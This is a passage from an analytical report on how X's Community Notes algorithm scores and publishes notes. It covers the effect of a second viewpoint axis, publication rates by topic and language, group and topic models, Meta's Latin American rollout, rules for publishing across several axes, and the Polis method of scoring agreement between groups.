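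Notes far out on the second axis also attract fewer ratings, an average of 58 compared with 118 for those nearest zero, and a note needs ratings to be published. To allow for this, Andreou and Sirivianos repeated the comparison with higher and higher minimum numbers of ratings, forming new groups each time:

| Minimum ratings | Published, group nearest zero | Published, group furthest from zero | Ratio |
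|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (all notes in the fit) | 45.8% | 2.7% | 17 |
| 20 | 63.1% | 6.1% | 10 |
| 50 | 71.9% | 9.5% | 8 |
| 100 | 71.5% | 11.7% | 6 |

A shortage of ratings therefore explains a good part of the gap, but a sixfold difference remains among notes with at least 100 ratings. This control is imperfect because the groups can still differ in how many ratings their notes have above that minimum, and because publication itself affects how many ratings a note collects.

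Left–right division is still the greater obstacle to publication. X published only 0.45% of notes that divide left from right but not the two ends of the second axis. One possible reason is that people with at least 50 ratings form two clusters on the first axis, while on the second they are concentrated in the middle and thin out gradually toward the ends. Fewer raters may therefore strongly oppose a note that offends one end of the second axis.

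The notes furthest out on the second axis don't appear partisan in a one-axis model. Among notes with at least 50 ratings, their average distance from zero on the single axis is 0.24, compared with 0.41 for all notes, so X's limit on the note factor probably isn't what keeps them unpublished. The problem is their low intercept, which a second axis doesn't raise. From the group nearest zero on the second axis to the group furthest out, the average intercept falls from 0.793 to 0.581 in the one-axis fit and from 0.801 to 0.563 in the two-axis fit. (These values are on a different scale from X's threshold of 0.40.) If X added the axis and kept its present rule, these notes would still go unpublished.

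Some notes far out on the second axis may be worse notes. A badly sourced note loses approval at both ends of the axis, which lowers its intercept. But division also lowers the intercept, because no rating can be higher than Helpful. If raters at one end reject a note, unanimous support at the other can't bring its average near the top. We would therefore expect intercepts to fall along the second axis even if the notes further out were just as accurate. The ratings can't separate the two explanations. That would require fact-checking a sample of notes from each group, which Andreou and Sirivianos did not do.

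They also found signs of the overlap in the third version of the example. Notes about immigration, elections and guns spread out almost exactly along the left–right axis. Notes about Ukraine and about Israel and Gaza varied about equally along both axes, so a purely left–right axis would capture only about half of that variation.

In election notes, trust in institutions can align almost completely with party. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes the belief that elections are rigged, and that the media, researchers and fact-checkers lie about it, as an article of faith in Donald Trump's movement. Whether to believe an election office is a question about an institution, but if the answer depends almost entirely on party, the model can record it as left–right disagreement and lose very little information.

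### Why scam notes pass easily

The same dataset gives publication rates for ten topics. The last column shows how far an average note on each topic lies from zero on the left–right axis, in either direction.

| Topic | Notes | Published | Left–right distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 27.2% | 0.267 |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,183 | 22.2% | 0.253 |
| AI and technology | 42,665 | 21.7% | 0.284 |
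| Ukraine and Russia | 38,589 | 12.6% | 0.307 |
| Guns | 11,640 | 11.3% | 0.431 |
| COVID and vaccines | 45,692 | 9.0% | 0.438 |
| Climate | 12,247 | 8.7% | 0.483 |
| Elections | 127,544 | 7.4% | 0.495 |
| Immigration | 26,955 | 6.7% | 0.530 |
| Israel and Gaza | 100,619 | 6.3% | 0.403 |

For most topics, the publication rate falls as left–right distance grows, but the rates for Ukraine and for Israel and Gaza are lower than this pattern would suggest. Ukraine notes are only slightly more divisive than AI notes on the left–right axis, yet X published 12.6% of them, compared with 21.7% of AI notes. Notes about Israel and Gaza are a little less divisive than notes about guns but have roughly half the publication rate. These are the two topics that spread diagonally across the two axes, so disagreement on the second axis could explain the shortfall. So could differences in the quality of the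 notes or in the number of ratings they received.

Notes that warn about scams do well because hardly anyone sides with the scammer. A warning about a fake giveaway is useful to people on the left and the right, whether or not they trust official institutions. Andreou and Sirivianos compared published notes near the center of the left–right axis with published notes that lean heavily to one side. The words most typical of the center included "scam", "giveaway", "ethereum" and "airdrop" (a handout of free crypto tokens).

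However, the scam category gives a favorable picture. Its keywords include "fake" and "hoax", so it isn't limited to fraud. The keyword sorting checked political topics first, so a note about a fake ballot went into elections, and the scam category got the less political fakes. Many scam notes may also repeat the same warning. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* reports that one contributor had written 33,186 notes by January 2025, apparently using automation, to flag accounts that impersonated others to promote crypto scams.

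Harmless jokes are another easy case. In *Community Notes and its Narrow Understanding of Disinformation*, Jude and Matamoros-Fernández (2025) describe a doctored screenshot that suggested Elon Musk had changed the color of the like button. Contributors wrote four notes on it, and X published one. Jude and Matamoros-Fernández suggest that such notes pass because everyone can see that the picture is fake and nobody has a stake in it.

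Sound election notes can also go unpublished. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) of ISD, a group that studies extremism and disinformation, reviewed the 25 proposed notes about the 2024 US elections that had the most votes. They report that 11 were accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but only two were published.

The pattern also appears outside fact-checking. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues applied bridging to 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple version could raise the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking but also push down links about controversial topics. A high publication rate for scam notes is therefore little evidence of how well the method handles a real dispute, left–right or otherwise.

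### Sport, religion and regional rivalry

Many disputes don't divide people along party lines. The forum post *Community Notes by X* objects that agreement between left and right may be a good sign of quality on some questions but probably not on many others. A conservative and a progressive who support the same football player have little disagreement to bridge when they rate a note about that player.

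Football fans bring their arguments to Community Notes, as three 2023 notes in the Birdwatch Archive show. In a December note, a contributor corrected a claim about Lionel Messi's record by pointing out that one of the supposed opponents, Eibar, wasn't in Spain's top division in 2013, and ended by mocking "Ronaldo fans and their sad coping mechanisms". The writer of an October note told contributors not to use the system to push "Ronaldo/Messi agendas". The writer of a September note disputed whether Cristiano Ronaldo had conceded that Messi was the better player.

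If fans rated such notes purely by loyalty to a player, and that loyalty were unrelated to politics, a note would pass only when one player's fans supplied at least 90% of the ratings. With a more even split, accurate corrections would get no verdict, and the model would give them low scores for appeal. Real fans may well be fairer. Raters can check the Eibar correction against a league table, and a Ronaldo fan who marked it Not Helpful might be objecting to the insult.

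X's guide gives "Messi" as an example of the keywords that assign posts to topics with their own models, so X evidently considers football worth attention. However, no one seems to have published measurements of how rival fans rate each other's notes. The archived notes show that the dispute exists but not how it affects publication.

Religion is not among the ten topics in the table, and there seems to be no documented note that divided raters by faith but not by politics. In a country where religion and party are correlated, the axis would capture part of a religious dispute. Where they aren't, a note about a small denomination would receive most of its ratings from outsiders, and those ratings could get it published even if every member rejected its account of their beliefs.

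A rivalry between two regions of one country could end like the earlier border dispute, which the country with more raters won, if one region had more raters and the two had similar politics. The Oversight Board's warning about dominant ethnic and linguistic groups describes this kind of risk. No study appears to have identified a published note that one region's raters had rejected as a group.

### When the minority knows more

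Experts are usually a small minority among raters. If 97 people without medical training mark a health note Helpful and three cardiologists mark it Not Helpful, approval is 97%. If the cardiologists are spread across the political spectrum, the intercept would be about 0.47. Their objection would lower it by 0.03, the same as an objection from any other three people. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, contributors who know a subject may also never come across the posts where their knowledge is needed.

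The nearest evidence comes from health notes. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined 634 notes that raters had judged Helpful and 634 that they had judged Not Helpful. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 first checked whether the cited sources were relevant to the post, then whether the note represented them faithfully. About a quarter of the Helpful notes failed one of the two checks. One failing note corrected a false claim that 90% of vaccinated people had an irreversible heart condition, but the page it cited didn't mention COVID vaccines.

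Two human experts then reviewed the 89 Helpful notes that had relevant sources but failed the second check. They traced the errors to claims that the source didn't support, distorted or selective readings, and conclusions that went further than the evidence. Wu and colleagues suspect that raters mistake fluent writing for accuracy, though they did not test this by varying the writing.

These checks cover how notes use their sources, which isn't quite the same as whether the notes are true. The note about heart conditions correctly contradicted the claim, even though its link was useless. De la Fuente and colleagues cite another study that found notes on vaccine misinformation accurate 97% of the time. The raters' verdicts also provide some information about quality, since 75% of the Helpful notes passed both checks, compared with 44% of the Not Helpful ones.

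None of this shows that a note passed despite experts' objections. X doesn't record which raters have medical training, so nobody can tell whether doctors rejected the faulty notes, approved them or never saw them. Lay and expert opinion may also differ more in some fields than in others. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2020 study by Bhuiyan and colleagues in which crowds' ratings of news credibility were closer to journalism experts' ratings than to science experts'.

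Sometimes a minority of raters should be outvoted. De la Fuente and colleagues found that most published notes about conspiracy theories dealt with fringe beliefs, such as a flat earth, a faked moon landing or weather manipulation. Believers in a flat earth are presumably rare among raters, so their objections would hardly affect a note's intercept. The model treats objections from three cardiologists the same way, because it has no information about which small group is right.

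### Whether small minorities stay in the data

The algorithm may also filter out raters who are repeatedly in the minority. In the pool with 95% approval, the dissenting 5% contradict the verdict every time they rate a note on the disputed subject. X requires raters to match the eventual verdict on about two-thirds of notes. A dissenter who agrees with every other verdict would still fail if more than a third of the notes counted were about that subject. If all the dissenters were filtered out, the note would have 100% approval and an intercept of 0.50, and the remaining ratings would show no sign of a dispute.

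Raters who want to avoid this could start voting with the majority. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, looked for this shift after September 2022, when the company began tying contributors' privileges to how well their ratings matched the verdicts. They used X's code to reconstruct raters' positions week by week. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that camp's average distance from zero fell from 0.522 to 0.413. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the policy change, the correlation between ratings and shared viewpoint fell from 0.792 to 0.525.

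Conformity would produce this pattern, but so might other changes. Twitter began showing notes to all its US users in October 2022, and new people and subjects arrived at about the same time. Alimohammadi and colleagues tried to account for newcomers and found that established raters' positions had shifted further than those of new raters. Even so, the weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could also mean that people had become fairer. The study also concerns the smaller camp on the axis that X already models. A minority on a missing axis would face the same incentive, but no one has measured how it responds.

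Researchers could use the public ratings to search for notes that were published despite a minority's objections. In the example, such a note has a high intercept with one axis and a much lower one with two, so they could list the published notes with the largest drops and read them. Andreou and Sirivianos report only group averages, which differ little between their two fits, even in the group furthest out on the second axis. Large drops are therefore probably not typical, but there could easily be a few thousand that barely change the averages. The search would miss disputes too small or too rarely rated to influence the second axis, which are the disputes where a minority has the least protection.

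## Separate models for topics, countries and languages

X fits the one-axis model several times, each time to a different part of the ratings, and combines the results into one verdict. This lets raters divide differently on different notes without a second axis. The same person can be at one end of the axis in the model for one topic and near the middle in the model for another.

### The main model and its extensions

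Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of X's public guide, distinguishes Core areas, such as the United States, where the program is well established, from Expansion areas, where it launched recently. The Core model determines the status of notes that got most of their ratings in Core areas, using ratings by people in those areas. The Expansion model adds ratings from the newer areas and covers the notes that the Core model leaves out. Both models use the same formula and settings.

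Two further kinds of model work on narrower sets of ratings:

| Model | Ratings it uses | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Ratings by people in established areas | Publish or reject a note |
| Expansion | Ratings from established and newer areas | Publish or reject a note |
| Group | Ratings by people in one region, country or language group | Publish a note that the wider models left without a verdict |
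| Topic | Ratings of notes about one topic | Block or delay publication |

The Core model still decides the status of most notes. An outside contributor's *Scoring Output Analysis* examined X's records for 2.56 million notes in February 2026 and found that Core had decided the status of 77% of them. The Core and Expansion models gave the same status 93.5% of the time. The analysis lists eight kinds of model, including Core with Topics, Expansion Plus and Multi-Group.

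The newest kind is the Gaussian model, which X began to pilot in November 2025. De la Fuente and colleagues describe it as a new way of combining ratings into a note's score, which X announced after critics complained that notes appeared too slowly. X hoped the model would identify many more helpful notes, and at first showed those notes only to a random test group. The model gives each note its own intercept and factor, and X's records can list it as the model that determined a note's status.

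Andreou and Sirivianos point out that the Gaussian model, like all the others, represents viewpoint with a single number. A better way of combining ratings could get more notes published, but it can't account for disagreements that the raters' positions don't reflect.

### Group models

X sorts raters into groups by region, country or language. Its code file *mf_group_scorer.py* sets up 14 numbered group models and one extra. Each model uses only its group's ratings and scores a note only if a member wrote it and members cast at least 80% of the ratings. The usual publication thresholds apply. According to X's guide, group models serve only to publish notes, mainly ones that fall just short in the wider models.

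A group model fitted only to one country's ratings gives that country an axis based on its own disputes, whereas the main model may combine unrelated disputes from two countries into one axis. The group model's zero point also depends on the group's raters rather than on raters worldwide.

But a group model can make disputes between countries worse. In the border dispute between countries A and B, suppose 85 people from A and 15 from B rate a note that gives A's version. Everyone from A marks it Helpful and everyone from B marks it Not Helpful. Each country's raters are split evenly between the two ends of the main axis. Approval is therefore about 85% at both ends, which gives an intercept of about 0.35, just too low for publication.

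If A has its own group model and someone from A wrote the note, the note qualifies for that model, which drops the 15 ratings from B. The remaining ratings are unanimous, so the intercept rises to 0.50. The group model can then publish a note that every rater from B rejected. This follows from the rules under the simplified arithmetic used earlier, but no one has documented such a case.

Group models often reach different results from the wider ones. In *Scoring Output Analysis*, their statuses matched those of Core or Expansion only about 57% of the time. Unrelated verdicts would have matched about 49% of the time, as implied by the analysis's measure of agreement beyond chance. Some of the difference may reflect real local disagreements that the main axis misses, though some may be noise, because a group model has fewer ratings to learn from.

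### Topic models

X launched its first topic models in March 2024. Community Notes' *Guide update for Topic Models* (2024) explains that the general models work well across a wide range of notes, but that X had found some topics "better represented with narrower modeling". The procedure has four steps:

1. X draws up a short list of search terms for each topic, such as "Messi" and "Ronaldo". If any note on a post contains a term from one list, the post and all its notes join that topic. A post that matches several lists stays unassigned for the moment.
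2. A classifier learns which other words are typical of each topic. It then assigns more posts, but only where it is confident.
3. X fits the one-axis model to the ratings of the topic's notes alone.
4. If a note's intercept in the topic model is below 0.25, or its factor is larger than 0.5 in either direction, X does not publish it.

The fourth step applies only if at least five raters from each side of the topic's axis have rated the note. In March 2025 X added a delay that gives a note more time to collect ratings if it otherwise qualifies for publication but its topic model doesn't yet have enough. A topic model cannot publish a note that the other models have left unpublished.

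Earlier versions of the code had topics for the war in Ukraine, the war in Gaza, and the rivalry between fans of Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo. *Scoring Output Analysis* lists four topic models in February 2026, but only by number, so we can't tell from the list whether football is still one of them or what the fourth topic is.

A topic model can detect disagreements that the main model misses, such as one between rival football fans. Suppose 95 Messi fans mark a note Helpful, five Ronaldo fans mark it Not Helpful, and football loyalty is unrelated to politics. In the main model, the note qualifies with an intercept of 0.45, like the earlier note with 95% approval. In a football model, the two groups of fans are at opposite ends of the axis. If zero is midway between them, the note has an intercept of 0 and a factor of 0.5, and X blocks it.

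A misplaced zero is unlikely to change this, because the intercept would reach 0.25 only if the zero were more than 56% of the way from the midpoint to the average rater.

The minimum of five raters on each side is a bigger limitation. Half the notes in Andreou and Sirivianos's data have 37 ratings or fewer, and five raters is about 14% of 37. A 5% minority would usually supply only one or two raters, so the topic model could not block the note, though X might delay it.

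The topic models do give small minorities one advantage, because they can still count raters whom the Core model has dropped. The Core model filters out raters who too often disagree with the eventual verdicts, so it may lose people who consistently dissent on one subject. The topic models skip this filter because, according to Community Notes, it tends to leave them with too few ratings for confident predictions.

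Separate models make sense for the two wars because notes about them spread diagonally across Andreou and Sirivianos's two axes. A model fitted to one war can align its single axis with that diagonal.

Topic models may also help explain why X publishes fewer notes about these wars than the left–right division over them would suggest. X has applied an extra test to notes on these subjects, which can stop or delay publication but never cause it. Nobody seems to have measured how many notes the test stops.

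### What separate axes leave out

Each topic model still has only one axis. People who rate notes about Ukraine may disagree about sending weapons and about whether to believe official casualty figures. If these two disagreements divide people differently, the topic model mostly captures whichever affects the ratings more and misses much of the other, as the main model does.

Someone at X also has to choose the topics. The main model can find a disagreement without anyone specifying its subject, but to create a topic model, X must already know that a subject divides people in an unusual way and pick words that identify it. A dispute between two religious denominations, for example, gets a model only if X creates one. The code in *mf_topic_scorer.py* allows each note at most one topic model, so a note about two topics can count in only one of them.

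Separate models also waste information. The earlier test with left-out topics showed that people's ratings on other topics help predict how they will rate notes about COVID. A COVID model would ignore those other ratings and estimate every rater's position from COVID notes alone, which would make the estimates less reliable for people who have rated only one or two such notes.

A second axis shared by all topics would use the ratings more efficiently and not require a list of topics. But it would give each rater the same two positions on everything, whereas separate topic models let a person who is far to the right on immigration be in the middle on Gaza. The two methods solve different problems, and X could use both.

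### Publication by language

Small language communities might fare badly because the axis doesn't fit their disagreements or because few people rate their notes. Andreou and Sirivianos tried to separate these explanations, using Greek as their main case.

Only 1,921 of the 2.33 million notes studied were in Greek script. X had published 149 of them, or 7.76%, compared with 10.85% of all notes. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, while the median for all notes was 37. Among Greek notes, 51% had fewer than 20 ratings, compared with 33% of all notes.

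To adjust for this, the researchers sorted notes into bands by number of ratings. They kept the Greek publication rate within each band but weighted the bands as if Greek notes had the same spread of rating counts as all notes. Suppose X published 2% of Greek notes with fewer than 20 ratings and 15% of the rest, for an overall Greek rate of about 8.4%. Using the worldwide share of notes with fewer than 20 ratings would raise that rate to about 10.7%, without any change in how X treated individual notes.

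With the real data, the adjustment raises the Greek rate to 11.68%, slightly above the overall figure. The margin of error runs from about 10% to 13.5%, so the difference from the overall rate could be chance. The researchers repeated the calculation for other languages:

| Notes | Published | Published after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 10.85% | 10.85% |
| Greek | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Hindi | 8.39% | 9.29% |
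| Arabic | 12.24% | 18.41% |
| Korean | 14.19% | 22.83% |
| Chinese | 14.66% | 13.43% |
| Japanese | 14.70% | 13.45% |

A language with few notes doesn't always have a low publication rate. Korean has only 916 notes, fewer than Greek, and the median Korean note had just 15 ratings, but X published a larger share of Korean notes than of notes overall. Of the ten languages studied, only Hindi stays below the overall rate after the adjustment.

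These figures are approximate because the researchers detected scripts and accents, not languages. Hindi here means anything in the Devanagari script, and most Spanish notes were counted as Portuguese. The data also exclude notes with fewer than five ratings, so a language in which many notes get fewer than five would look better served than it is. The adjustment may also be too generous. Publication attracts ratings, so a low number of ratings is partly a result of staying unpublished.

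None of the 149 published Greek notes owed its status to a group model, and X's records assign no group to 1,885 of the 1,921 Greek notes. The extra models have so far left out Greek contributors, who might seem to need one most. But a Greek model would not add ratings, so it would still have few to work with.

Most of the Greek shortfall therefore seems to come from too few ratings, but the left–right axis may also contribute. Whatever the number of ratings, Greek notes divide raters less than average on that axis but considerably more on the second one. In every band below 100 ratings, X published a smaller share of Greek notes than of all notes. The Greek rate catches up only because X published such a large share of the Greek notes with at least 100 ratings. Among notes with 100 to 499 ratings, X published 31% of the Greek ones and 18% of all notes.

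That pattern could mean that the second disagreement holds back notes with few ratings, or that Greek notes attract many ratings mainly when they are good, and we can't tell which from the figures. For Hindi, a shortage of ratings explains less than half of the gap. The rest could come from the notes' subjects or quality, the mix of raters, or a poorly fitting axis.

Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting more raters in small languages and perhaps translating notes so that more people can rate them. They advise against lowering the threshold for small communities, where an organized group would need the fewest people to get a note published. Recruiting more raters would address the shortage, but the model would still be unable to represent a second disagreement.

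### Meta's expansion to Latin America

Meta faces the same choice between pooling countries and separating them. Its test of Community Notes covers Mexico, the six Spanish-speaking countries of Central America and the nine of South America. According to Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, people there can sign up as contributors, but the public sees no notes during the test, and independent fact-checking continues.

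Meta's *Community Notes* page says the company will consider a full launch once it is confident that the product works well. It would then begin publishing notes in these countries and move away from its fact-checking program. Meta has promised to evaluate each country separately. Mündges objects that the company has not said what publication rate or speed would be good enough, or what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

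A single model for all 16 countries would let Mexicans rate notes from Uruguay, which would help with the shortage of raters that held back Greek notes. But it could also let the larger country win a dispute between two countries. Separate models would give each country its own axis, but the smallest countries might not have enough raters to fit one reliably.

In November 2025 Meta's Oversight Board agreed to advise on which factors should lead the company to leave a country out of Community Notes. The Board made its recommendations conditional because it could not answer Meta's questions conclusively without more testing and detailed data. According to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match for AI disinformation*, the Board advised Meta not to launch in countries that are in crisis or prolonged conflict, that have a history of coordinated disinformation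 networks, or where people have persistent trouble getting internet access. Meta should also stay out of countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies until it can show that it protects contributors' identities. It should not launch before or during a major election if its safeguards are inadequate.

The advice on repressive governments matters even for a test that doesn't publish notes, because contributors are already signing up. The 16 countries include Nicaragua, whose government has jailed and exiled critics.

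The Board also criticized the single axis because two majority groups that disagree about politics can share a prejudice against a minority, and that prejudice can become the "bridge" that gets a harmful note published. A consortium of South Asian organizations gave the Board evidence of this in India, where political divisions overlap with religion, language, ethnicity and caste. For countries with several such divisions, the Board advised "extreme caution" but did not tell Meta to keep Community Notes out.

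A separate model for each country would not remove this danger, because a country's majority and minority would be in the same model. A topic model might catch such a note, but only if the company had created one for that subject and enough members of the minority had rated the note.

Outsiders know little about which of these designs Meta uses. The company has said that it built its system on X's open-source algorithm, and the Board found no sign that its program would differ substantially from X's. But de la Fuente and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had published neither its own algorithm nor its notes and ratings. Researchers could trace the Greek shortfall on X because X releases that data. They cannot yet look for similar shortfalls in Meta's notes or check whether Meta fits one model to all 16 countries.

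## Publication rules for more than one axis

If X added a second axis, it would also need a new rule for publishing notes. With one axis, a note has to appeal to people on both sides of zero. With two, X would have to decide which sides must agree, and the ratings don't fully determine what the sides are.

### Why someone has to fix the direction of the axes

In a hypothetical example, each rater is at +1 (right) or −1 (left) on the first axis and at +1 (trusts institutions) or −1 (distrusts them) on the second. The four resulting camps are equal in size. A note about vaccines is at 0 on the first axis and 0.3 on the second.

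The viewpoint term adds the products on the two axes. If the rest of the formula comes to 0.6, the predicted rating is 0.9 for trusting raters and 0.3 for distrusting ones, whatever their politics. If raters use only Helpful and Not Helpful, these ratings correspond to approval rates of 90% and 30%.

Now turn both axes by 45 degrees:

| | Original positions | Positions after the turn | Approval |
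|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting right | 1 and 1 | 1.41 and 0 | 90% |
| Trusting left | −1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 | 90% |
| Distrusting right | 1 and −1 | 0 and −1.41 | 30% |
| Distrusting left | −1 and −1 | −1.41 and 0 | 30% |
| The note | 0 and 0.3 | 0.21 and 0.21 | |

Every prediction stays the same. For the trusting left, the viewpoint term was (−1 × 0) + (1 × 0.3), and it is now (0 × 0.21) + (1.41 × 0.21), which is also 0.3. The penalties stay the same too, because a turn doesn't change anyone's distance from zero. The ratings therefore give no reason to prefer either version.

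But rotating the axes changes which groups count as opposite sides. Before the rotation, left and right each gave the note 60% approval. Afterward, the first axis runs from the distrusting left to the trusting right, and the second from the distrusting right to the trusting left. The note now has 90% approval at one end of each axis and 30% at the other, so it seems to bridge neither divide.

X's limit on the note factor has the same problem. A note at 0 and 0.6 would break a limit of 0.5 on each axis, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the same note at 0.42 and 0.42, so it passes. X could avoid this by limiting the note's distance from zero, which is 0.6 either way. A rule based on that distance and the note intercept would give the same result at any rotation, but it would treat a split over party and a split over trust the same.

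Andreou and Sirivianos set the angle of the axes using the direction in which notes vary most, but that direction depends on which notes people write. A war or an election could therefore rotate the axes and change the verdicts on older notes. The axes rotate more easily when the variation along them is closer to equal, and the first axis's share of that variation was only 53.8% in the July 2026 data. X could stabilize the axes by matching each new fit to the previous positions of a fixed set of raters, but someone would still have to choose the original angle.

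### Three rules for the same note

Suppose X has settled on left–right and trust as its axes. It could require approval from both sides of every axis, or from both sides of any one axis. It could also sort raters into groups by their positions and require approval from every group. Here is how the vaccine note would fare if each side or group had to give it at least 50% approval:

| Rule | Lowest approval that counts | Result |
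|---|---|---|
| Both sides of every axis | 30%, from distrusting raters | Not published |
| Both sides of any one axis | 60%, from left and right | Published |
| Every group, if the groups are left and right | 60% | Published |
| Every group, if the groups are the four camps | 30%, from both distrusting camps | Not published |

Requiring agreement on every axis risks holding back accurate notes. Even if the vaccine note correctly reports a health agency's figures, people who distrust the agency can block it. Each further axis adds two more sides that can block a note. This rule would be stricter than the present one, which already leaves most notes unpublished.

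If agreement on any one axis were enough, X could publish a note that one side of another axis rejects. For example, a one-sided political note could get through if trusting and distrusting raters liked it equally. Each additional axis would give such notes another way to qualify.

A high bar reduces this risk. With an 80% bar, the vaccine note fails under all the rules, because its overall approval is 60% and at least one side of any axis must be at or below that figure. If both axes split raters evenly, any note that gets 80% from left and right must get at least 60% from the less favorable side of the trust axis. But a high bar doesn't protect a small minority spread evenly across left and right.

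Sorting raters into groups solves the problem of choosing an angle for the axes, because common methods use the distances between people, which don't change when the axes are rotated. But the result depends on which groups the method finds. Among active raters, Andreou and Sirivianos found two clusters on the first axis but not on the second. A method that looks for separate clusters would therefore probably find left and right, with trusting and distrusting people mixed in both. It would publish the vaccine note at the 50% bar without detecting the split over trust.

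### How many ratings the rules need

One axis divides raters into two groups, two axes into four, and three into eight. X's topic models already require five raters from each side before they can block a note. If X required five from every group, a note would need at least 10 ratings with one axis, 20 with two and 40 with three.

These minimums assume that ratings are spread evenly across the camps. Suppose the left–right split is 60 to 40, the trust split is 80 to 20, and the two are unrelated. The smallest camp then contains 8% of raters. If raters arrive at random, a note needs an average of 62.5 ratings to get five from that camp. A third axis, also unrelated to the others and split 70 to 30, would shrink the smallest camp to 2.4% and raise the average to 208. Half of all notes in the June data have 37 ratings or fewer.

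X could instead require five raters on each side of each axis, without requiring every combination of sides. Ten people could be enough, since each one counts on both axes. But if five were from the trusting left and five from the distrusting right, nobody could tell whether a split between the two groups was about party or trust. Distinguishing the two would require raters from the trusting right and the distrusting left.

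### How Polis scores agreement between groups

Polis, the consultation tool used in Taiwan, has long worked with two axes and groups. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe its method:

1. Polis records each vote as +1 for agree, −1 for disagree or 0 for pass. It drops people with fewer than seven votes and fills each missing vote with the average for that comment.
2. It places everyone on a two-dimensional map that preserves as much of the variation in the votes as possible.
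3. It tries sorting people into two, three, four and five groups, and picks the number that gives the most compact and best separated groups. A new number has to win four times in a row before Polis adopts it.
4. It estimates how likely each group is to agree with each comment, then multiplies the estimates together.

The formulas for the last step are:

P(group, comment) = (1 + number in the group who agree) / (2 + number in the group who voted)

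group-informed consensus = P(group 1, comment) × P(group 2, comment) × … for all groups

The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from producing an extreme estimate. If eight of ten voters in one group agree, its estimate is 9/12, or 0.75. A group with no votes gets 0.5. The comment's score would then be 0.375.

A small group can sharply lower a comment's score. If 95 people in one group all agree and five people in another all disagree, the estimates are about 0.99 and 0.14, and the score is 0.14. A comment with about 75% support in both groups would score around 0.56. *Group Informed Consensus*, from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains that this is intentional and that one small, united group should be able to keep a comment from scoring highly. In the one-axis example, by contrast, a note still qualified for publication when a group making up 5% of raters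 unanimously rejected it.

This protection works only if Polis puts those five people in a group of their own. If they vote like everyone else on most comments, Polis probably won't do that. The nonprofit acknowledges that the score can vary a lot with the choice of groups, and the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* says there is no single right way to find the groups.

The score also falls as the number of groups rises. A comment with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.41 with four. This doesn't matter for ranking comments within one consultation, but X would have to adjust for the number of groups to use the product with a fixed publication threshold.

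A simpler alternative is to score a comment by its lowest approval rate in any group. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows how this minimum can differ from the product of the groups' approval rates. Suppose a population has one group of 70 people and another of 30, and 60 people approve of a comment. If 42 of the 70 and 18 of the 30 approve, both rates are 60%, so the minimum is 0.60 and the product is 0.36. If 30 approve in each group, the rates are 43% and 100%, so the minimum falls to 0.43 but the product rises to 0.43. In practice the difference may be small, since *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that the two scores track each other closely on Polis data.

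Errors in grouping seem more serious. Blair and colleagues applied the Polis method to ballots on which 2,836 voters had marked every candidate they approved of in the 2007 French presidential election. François Bayrou, a centrist, had 47% approval and supporters from across the spectrum, but the method ranked him 11th out of 12. Two other bridging scores ranked him first.

The researchers then hid some of the votes to see how much the rankings changed. When they kept only a small share, chosen the way Polis chooses which comments to show people, the Polis ranking tended to run opposite to the ranking from the full data. Real Polis consultations typically have about 15% of the possible votes. They also have many more comments than an election has candidates, so the test may not reflect exactly how they behave. But Community Notes has ratings for fewer than one in 10,000 possible user-note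 pairs, and filling in the rest with averages, as Polis does, would leave almost no real information about who disagrees with whom.

### Averaging over many divisions

Blair and colleagues propose grouping people by whether they approve of each comment, rather than using a fixed set of groups. To score comment A, their method measures how much support it has among those who approve of comment B and among those who don't, repeats this for every other comment, and averages the results.

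In the earlier example, 100 raters divided over trait A on 60 notes and over an unrelated trait B on 40. Suppose A is party and B is trust, and a note's score on each division is the lower of the two sides' approval rates. A note that all trusting raters like and all distrusting raters reject scores 0.5 on each of the 60 party divisions and 0 on each of the 40 trust divisions, for an average of 0.30. A note that divides raters purely by party averages 0.20, and one that everybody likes averages 1.

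This method doesn't require choosing axes, angles or a number of groups. It gives the trust note partial credit for uniting left and right, whereas the other rules either accept or reject it. But the weight of a disagreement still depends on how many notes are about it. If only one note in 100 were about a religious dispute, total rejection by one side would lower a note's score by at most 0.01.

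The rankings from this method changed much less when votes were missing, but to use it, X would need people who had rated both notes in each pair it compared. With 2.33 million notes, most pairs probably have few or no such people.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

One project used the Community Notes model alongside group approval rates on a divide outside American party politics. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes dialogues held with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organizations, from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. More than 100 peacebuilders took part.

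The organizers chose the three sides themselves: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They decided against using just two, Israelis and Palestinians, because Palestinian citizens of Israel might not fully identify with either. Each side first held its own dialogue, then about 120 people joined a common one in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

Participants wrote short answers to questions and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could vote on all of them, so software predicted the missing votes. The researchers then looked for common ground in two ways:

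- They calculated each answer's approval rate in every demographic group and kept the answers whose lowest rate was above a threshold.
- They fitted the Community Notes model to the votes and kept answers with a high intercept and a factor near zero.

The researchers used both because the first method becomes very strict when there are many groups. If people are also grouped by age, gender and religiosity, an answer that unites Israelis and Palestinians can fail because the software predicts, perhaps wrongly, that one small subgroup would reject it. They pooled the answers from both methods, so an answer needed to pass only one.

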